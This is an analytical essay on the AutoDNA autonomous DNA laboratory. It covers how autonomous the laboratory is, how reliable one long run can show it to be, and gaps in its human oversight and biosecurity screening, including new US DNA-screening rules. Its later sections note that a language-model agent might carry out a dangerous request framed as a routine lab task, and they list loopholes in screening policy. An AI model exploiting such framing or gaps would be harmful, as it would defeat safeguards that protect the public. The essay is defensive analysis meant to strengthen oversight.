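The five-level scale in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* has the same problem. Its third level, the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, requires a system to complete at least one cycle of the scientific method and to need people only for anomalies. AutoDNA may well have needed people only for anomalies, but it stored a quotation rather than testing a hypothesis.

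The levels in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) are easier to apply. At level 3, machine-written procedures control the equipment, but a person approves key steps or resolves exceptions. At level 4, the system selects and runs experiments within safe limits set by people, using automated measurements and feedback. At level 5, the system must change its plans and recover from failures with very little human help.

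The storage run belongs at level 3 if people had to step in when equipment failed, and closer to level 4 if they didn't. According to the same review, a plan written by a language model isn't enough for the highest level, and a system has to demonstrate authority to act, feedback, recovery and constraints. AutoDNA's agents clearly had authority to act, because their code moved real instruments. They also worked under constraints, including the stock of reagents. The accounts of the storage run contain less information about feedback and none about recovery.

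"Workflow autonomy", a term from *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), describes the run better than any of these. It is level 2 on the paper's scale from 0 to 5, where a system combines several scientific tasks. At level 4, the system would also come up with its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad area chosen by people, which nobody asked AutoDNA to do here.

### The developers' case

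AutoDNA's developers see their system as more than a combination of tasks. According to 网易科技, they object to "add-on" systems because an AI that does one isolated job has trouble understanding the experiment as a whole.

In AutoDNA, the planner is supposed to have that picture because it coordinates the other agents. According to 江, this lets the model connect design, experiment and optimisation, and keep adjusting the plan.

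The storage run supports this somewhat, because its stages depend on one another. The code had to produce strands that AutoDNA could build. The strands were too short for the sequencer, so the plan for reading them had to include a way to make them longer. The decoder had to reverse the same code the planner had used about a week earlier. In the preprint version, the planner was responsible for all three. An AI that only searched the literature or analysed the final data couldn't have kept all of this consistent.

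Milad Abolhasani, who developed the four-part scale with Amanda Volk, expects science to have many automated laboratories in the future. According to VnExpress, Abolhasani praised AutoDNA more for its automation and integration than for its agents' judgement.

It still counts for something, since getting machines from different makers to work together is one of the hard parts of building such a laboratory. (VnExpress published it in Vietnamese, so some of the original wording may have been lost.)

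Wu and colleagues haven't tested whether the overview makes a difference. They tested the program developer with and without the instrument descriptions, but they don't report a similar test without the planner. They could measure the planner's contribution by giving the same agents and instruments a workflow set in advance by an expert, then comparing how often each version finishes and how well it handles failures.

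The planner's choice of a single check base also raises doubts about how much it used its overview. A single check base can't locate a missing base, and a planner that took AutoDNA's earlier errors into account might have chosen a code that can. The planner may have relied on having many copies of each strand, which did prove to be enough, but the preprint doesn't give the planner's reasoning.

### The case for a narrower reading

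A sceptic could describe the run as a long piece of automation with some AI planning at the beginning. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* distinguishes "integrated robotic workcells", in which robots carry samples between instruments to run a defined series of steps, from self-driving laboratories, which also use machine learning to choose each successive experiment. Once AutoDNA's agents had written their programs, the laboratory worked much like a workcell, although AI had written the series of steps.

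The task was also well known. The preprint's reference list includes papers on the two earlier machines and a 2020 laboratory protocol called "Reading and writing digital data in DNA". The language model's training data probably included such material, so the planner had less to work out than a reader might assume from the length of the run.

The developers could reply that most laboratory work consists of known tasks, which people still spend years learning to do, and that a published protocol doesn't contain code for the particular machines in Shanghai. Someone who follows a textbook method without supervision is still working independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting autonomy separately from the importance of the discovery. The sentence written into the DNA had no scientific importance, but that doesn't show how independently the agents worked.

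A stronger objection is that the agents began synthesis, which probably took most of the steps, with a procedure that had already worked.

The agents found the recipe themselves in a separate experiment. Reusing it doesn't make AutoDNA as a whole less autonomous, just as a scientist isn't less independent for looking up last month's result in a notebook, and repeating the search for every message would have been wasteful. But the search doesn't make the storage run itself more autonomous, because that would count the same achievement twice.

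A third limitation is that anyone could check the run's result by seeing whether the sentence came back. In most research, a system has to decide whether a faint signal is real, whether a surprising result is a mistake, and when it has enough evidence to stop. The storage run required none of these decisions at the end. The cancer test in the Nature version, which might seem closer to real research, also had a known answer. EconoTimes reports that AutoDNA found a mutation called KRAS G13D, which clinical testing had also found.

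However, a checkable answer is a great advantage in a first demonstration. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists some problems that can ruin a biological experiment unnoticed, such as contamination, mixed-up samples and conditions that drift over time. If AutoDNA had swapped two tubes halfway through the synthesis, two strands would probably have come out wrong and the text might have been garbled. With a more open-ended experiment, the developers might have got a plausible result and never discovered the mistake.

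On balance, the narrower reading fits the storage run better. The evidence that AutoDNA's agents can change course comes mainly from the recipe search and the experiment with the busy heater. The storage run also shows that their plans and code kept working through a much longer procedure.

### What the hours and steps measure

The two most quoted figures for the Nature version, 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps, are poor measures of how many decisions the agents made. A chemical reaction takes the same time whether an agent or a person started it, and the language model makes no decisions while a tube sits at a constant temperature.

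Most of the steps probably came from repeating the short cycle that adds a base. If each of the cycle's four parts takes four calls (add a liquid, mix it, apply the magnet and draw the liquid off), one base takes 16 calls and 624 bases take 9,984. A short loop in a program can therefore produce a total close to AutoDNA's. This is only a rough illustration, because a multichannel pipette can serve several strands in one call and the other stages need steps as well.

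For the same reason, a sentence twice as long would need nearly twice as many steps but hardly any new decisions. A one-word message would need far fewer steps, but the planner would still have to design a code, arrange the synthesis, plan the sequencing and decode the result.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a measure that comes closer to autonomy. It divides the number of points where a person has to intervene by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow:

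*R*ₕ = *N*(mandatory human interventions) / *N*(consequential decisions)

Neither number is available for the storage run, but a hypothetical example shows why the second one matters. If the agents made 50 important decisions and needed a person for one more, the rate would be 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Counting all 11,382 hardware steps as decisions would lower the rate to below 0.01 percent and make the same run look about 200 times more independent.

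The figure of 203.5 hours has a similar weakness. It is an assisted operating time by Volk and Abolhasani's definition, because people restocked the laboratory throughout. The unassisted time, which is the longest AutoDNA worked before it needed human help, is not in the published accounts. It could have been several days or only a few hours. A laboratory that wants to leave the machines alone over a weekend would find that number more useful.

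The figures do give some evidence about execution, because the robotic arm had to keep putting tubes in the right places and the pipettes had to keep delivering the right liquids for more than a week. 江 writes that the run verified AutoDNA's ability to coordinate many kinds of equipment over a long period. The run showed that AutoDNA can do this, but not how often it would succeed.

### How reliable AutoDNA is

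A long procedure can fail even if each step is very reliable. Suppose that every hardware step has the same chance *p* of success, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ruins the run. The chance of completing all 11,382 steps is then *p*¹¹³⁸². For that chance to be one half, *p* must be about 0.99994, which means an average of one failure in about 16,400 steps.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 11,382 steps |
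|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 99.99% | 32% |
| 99.994% | about 50% |
| 99.999% | 89% |

A robot that makes one mistake per thousand steps would be reliable enough for many short experiments, but under these assumptions it would almost never finish this one.

The real procedure could probably tolerate more errors. If a gripper misses a tube, the system may be able to try again, and a slightly weak wash may damage only some of the many copies of a strand. But real failures tend to come in groups. A badly aligned arm can miss the same position every time, and one spoiled bottle of enzyme can affect dozens of strands. Neither version's published figures include the number of steps that failed or that AutoDNA had to repeat, so the 99.994 percent figure isn't a measurement of AutoDNA and only illustrates how demanding the task was.

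One finished run doesn't show that AutoDNA is about this reliable, because an unreliable system can succeed once by luck. If only 5 percent of its runs succeeded, there would still be a 5 percent chance that the first attempt worked. One success in one attempt therefore supports a lower bound of 5 percent on the success rate, at 95 percent confidence.

A system at that lower bound would succeed once in 20 attempts, on average. In the simple model, each of its steps would be about 99.974 percent reliable, or fail once in 3,800 steps. So although the run is fairly good evidence that individual steps rarely fail, it is very weak evidence that the next run would succeed.

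Repeated successes would raise the bound quickly at first. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, it is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*. The last column below assumes consecutive runs of 203.5 hours each.

| Successful runs without a failure | Lower bound on success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.5 days |
| 2 | 22% | 17 days |
| 5 | 55% | 42 days |
| 10 | 74% | 85 days |
| 59 | 95% | 500 days |

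Wu and colleagues report one storage run in the preprint and don't mention repeats, failed attempts or a success rate. 网易科技 also describes one completed storage cycle in the Nature version. The times and step counts differ between the two versions, so they probably describe separate runs. If there were no other runs, AutoDNA would have succeeded in two out of two attempts, which raises the lower bound on its success rate to 22 percent. But the developers may have changed AutoDNA between the runs, in which case each run used a slightly different system.

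Unreported failures would matter much more. Researchers naturally publish the run that worked. If a system succeeded only one time in five, a team that tried ten times would still have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Nothing suggests that there were unreported failures here, but the published accounts don't rule them out.

Volk and Abolhasani recommend reporting the average operating time across trials as well as the longest. *Molecular LLM Agents* proposes a completion rate, the share of attempts that finish. A single successful run has a completion rate of 100 percent, so the rate is informative only when the developers also report the number of attempts.

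The team could learn more in under 500 days by running the experiment ten times with five-letter words. Each word contains 40 bits, which would fit on nine strands if AutoDNA used the same layout and a no-repeat code. The ten runs would need 90 strands, only 12 more than the Hawking sentence. They would put less strain on the robots than one long run, but the agents would have to plan, write, read and decode ten times. Preferably, each run would use a different word, and the team would count every time somebody had to help.

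## Oversight of a laboratory that makes DNA on request

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questions whether people supervise AutoDNA closely enough. Lucks objected to *Nature* reporter Heidi Ledford, in comments that Turner quotes, that users start an experiment and are then no longer "in the loop". Haibo Chen, who co-leads the AutoDNA project, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated plan for biosafety (preventing accidents with biological material) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse). Chen said it would also need steps that require a person's permission, and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

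The two don't seem to disagree much. People did visit the machines during the storage run to refill supplies and clear away waste, but that gave them little idea of what AutoDNA was making, because someone refilling the bottle of G can't tell which strands the G will go into.

### What AutoDNA has so far

| What Chen says the laboratory would need | What the accounts of AutoDNA describe |
|---|---|
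| A biosafety and biosecurity plan | No such plan |
| Human authorisation steps | None between the request and the experiment |
| Monitoring of experiments in progress | Agents track the instruments and check results |
| A way to pause experiments | An agent can pause a program |

In the workflow that Wu and colleagues describe, a request goes from the planner to the program developer and then to the hardware executor and validator without a person approving any step. They present this as an advantage. In the preprint's multi-user demonstration, the hardware executor and validator did pause a program, but only because two experiments needed the same heater.

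江 mentions a control terminal that runs on the operating system OpenHarmony. People may be able to watch or stop experiments from it, though 江 doesn't describe its functions, and anyone in the room could presumably switch the machines off. So AutoDNA seems to have much of the software it would need for monitoring and pausing, but appears to lack the plan and the authorisation steps.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how people keep watch at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials overnight. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. The system alerts a person only after something has gone wrong, so nobody is notified about an experiment that runs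 smoothly, whatever it is making.

Authorisation has to come earlier, and it could add little time. A person asked to approve every hardware step of the storage run would have faced a request about every 64 seconds for more than eight days, and nobody would have read them all properly. Two approvals would probably have been enough, one before synthesis and one before sequencing. At an hour each, they would have made the 203.5-hour run about 1 percent longer.

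Agents can change a plan after someone has approved it, which complicates oversight. Moving a tube from a heater to a thermal cycler hardly needs another review, but using a new sequence or a new biological sample should require one.

The approver should also be someone other than the user, such as a university's biosafety officer. AutoDNA's developers want to serve people who aren't specialists, who can't easily judge the dangers of a method they don't know.

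### Why the simulation can't answer the second question

In the *Nature* commentary, James Zou distinguishes operational safety, which concerns whether an experiment will run correctly without spoiling samples or damaging instruments, from biosecurity, which concerns whether anyone should run it at all. According to Turner, Zou considers screening proposed experiments a key safeguard once more people can use autonomous laboratories.

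AutoDNA's simulation tracks liquid volumes, instrument settings and tube positions, so it helps only with operational safety. To make the strand AAACCCGC from the encoding example, the pipette adds blocked G from one bottle to the tube in the seventh cycle. To make AAACCCTC, it would add the same volume of blocked T from another bottle. The volumes and positions would be equally valid, so the simulation would pass both.

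The same goes for the other bases in the message. The simulation has no information about what a sequence is for and would pass any of the more than 10³⁷⁵ ways to fill 624 places with four bases, as long as the bottles held enough liquid.

An experiment that fails the simulation can also be harmless. For example, the simulation caught a premature fluorescence reading that would have wasted time and reagents but endangered no one.

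AutoDNA's other checks have the same limitation. 江 lists program checking, instrument-state tracking and scheduling, all of which help experiments run properly. The reagent manager's stock list rules out some experiments, but it hardly restricts DNA synthesis, because the same four bases can make any sequence.

The language model might refuse a dangerous request on its own, since companies train general-purpose models to refuse some of them. This could be useful, but neither Turner nor 网易科技 mentions testing it in AutoDNA. Relying on this would also mean that the same model both plans the experiment and decides whether to allow it.

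### Harmless strands and a broader concern

The storage run posed no biological danger. Its strands encoded a quotation and were too short to identify any organism. There are only 65,536 possible sequences of eight bases, so each would appear roughly 46,000 times in a random sequence as long as the human genome (about three billion bases).

A virus needs far more DNA or RNA than that. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 at about 30,000 bases and calls this surprisingly short. At the Nature version's stepwise yield of 97.8 percent, fewer than one in a billion strands of even 1,000 bases would be free of mistakes.

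AutoDNA's other demonstrations also involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner adds that the *Nature* paper doesn't show that novices could do dangerous biological work, or measure how much AutoDNA would help them. The developers could start to measure this by having beginners do a harmless experiment that normally takes practice, some with AutoDNA and some by hand.

Turner still thinks there is reason for concern, because an automated laboratory reduces how much tacit knowledge its user needs. Tacit knowledge is the skill people pick up by doing experiments and find hard to write down, such as recognising when magnetic beads are about to clump. AutoDNA's builders put this expertise into the instruments and procedures, so the person who makes the request doesn't have to supply it. That could open useful research to many more people, but it also lowers a barrier for anyone who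 wants to do harm.

There is good reason not to be alarmed by the present system. Nobody can walk into the Shanghai laboratory and type a request, and AutoDNA needs expensive equipment and people to stock it, who might notice something odd. These reasons apply less well to laboratories that sell their services. According to Scientific American, Ginkgo Bioworks now runs a "cloud lab", where scientists around the world can submit an experiment, get a price and have the work done remotely. Wu and colleagues hope for something similar, which they call "science-as-a-service".

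The operator of such a service may never meet the user, but every request has to pass through the operator's system, which makes that system a convenient place to check requests. IFP makes the same point about companies that sell DNA, since an order shows what the customer wants and who the customer is.

### The safeguards

Turner proposes screening experiments before they run, controlling who has access, and keeping good records of who authorised the work.

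AutoDNA would need to screen at two points. The researchers' first request contained an English sentence and no DNA sequence, so a check then could consider only the purpose of the work. The 624 bases existed only after the planner had encoded the sentence. A second check would have to come after encoding and before synthesis, and should examine all the strands together, because little can be learned from a single short strand. In more ordinary biology, where users may ask for a particular gene, the sequence check would be much more informative.

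Access controls could give users different permissions. For example, a student might be allowed to store text or run an approved test, while a request for a new gene would go to a specialist.

Software can log every hardware step automatically, but a list of 11,382 calls to pipettes and robotic arms doesn't show who requested the DNA or who agreed to make it. AutoDNA can also merge programs and share instruments between users, so the records would have to link each tube to a person and an approval.

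Turner also wants evaluators to test the complete system, with agents that can take actions and not just write text. A language model might refuse a dangerous request in a chat window but carry out part of it when it is presented as a routine laboratory task. Evaluators could test this without using anything dangerous by putting a harmless sequence on the prohibited list, asking for it in various ways, and checking whether the laboratory stops before synthesis begins. They should also count false alarms, because staff will start to ignore a screen that keeps blocking ordinary work.

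Researchers have begun to study parts of this problem. Turner cites 2026 reports by the research organisation RAND, including one on software barriers that restrict agents' use of biological tools and another that tests whether agents can help people evade DNA screening.

### What the new American rules cover

On 5 November 2026, within a day of AutoDNA's appearance in *Nature*, the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, summarises the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 bases or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least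 eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It also covers, at least in part, DNA that laboratories make in-house. Federally funded researchers must buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, from certified suppliers too. The machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. AutoDNA's simulation doesn't provide this kind of check. Earlier guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises for the US health department, only recommended that manufacturers have sequences checked before synthesis and verify their customers.

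*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that *Science* gathered from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to set the standards and test the screening systems, will get enough money to do so in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but points out that it doesn't cover short pieces of DNA, which people can join into longer ones. He also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers, who might also have to approve an autonomous laboratory's experiments.

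Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many synthesizers already in use, but doesn't require them to. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy wouldn't have affected the Hawking run, because AutoDNA is in Shanghai, where Chinese law applies, and its strands were 42 bases below the threshold. The second reason might not last, because about a third of AutoDNA's 50-base strands would be perfect if it kept up its 97.8 percent yield for 50 cycles.

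The policy may not cover an American copy of AutoDNA either, even one with federal funding. The rules NTI describes apply when a laboratory buys DNA or a synthesizer. AutoDNA makes its DNA with pipettes, a robotic arm and other general-purpose equipment. If regulators don't count that combination as a synthesizer, the requirement for a machine to block unauthorised jobs may not apply.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. NTI wants Congress to close this gap with a law that covers all suppliers, and bills are pending in both chambers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of such a law. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

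Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies want access to the American market. That incentive would affect AutoDNA only if it began selling DNA or experiments to customers in the United States.
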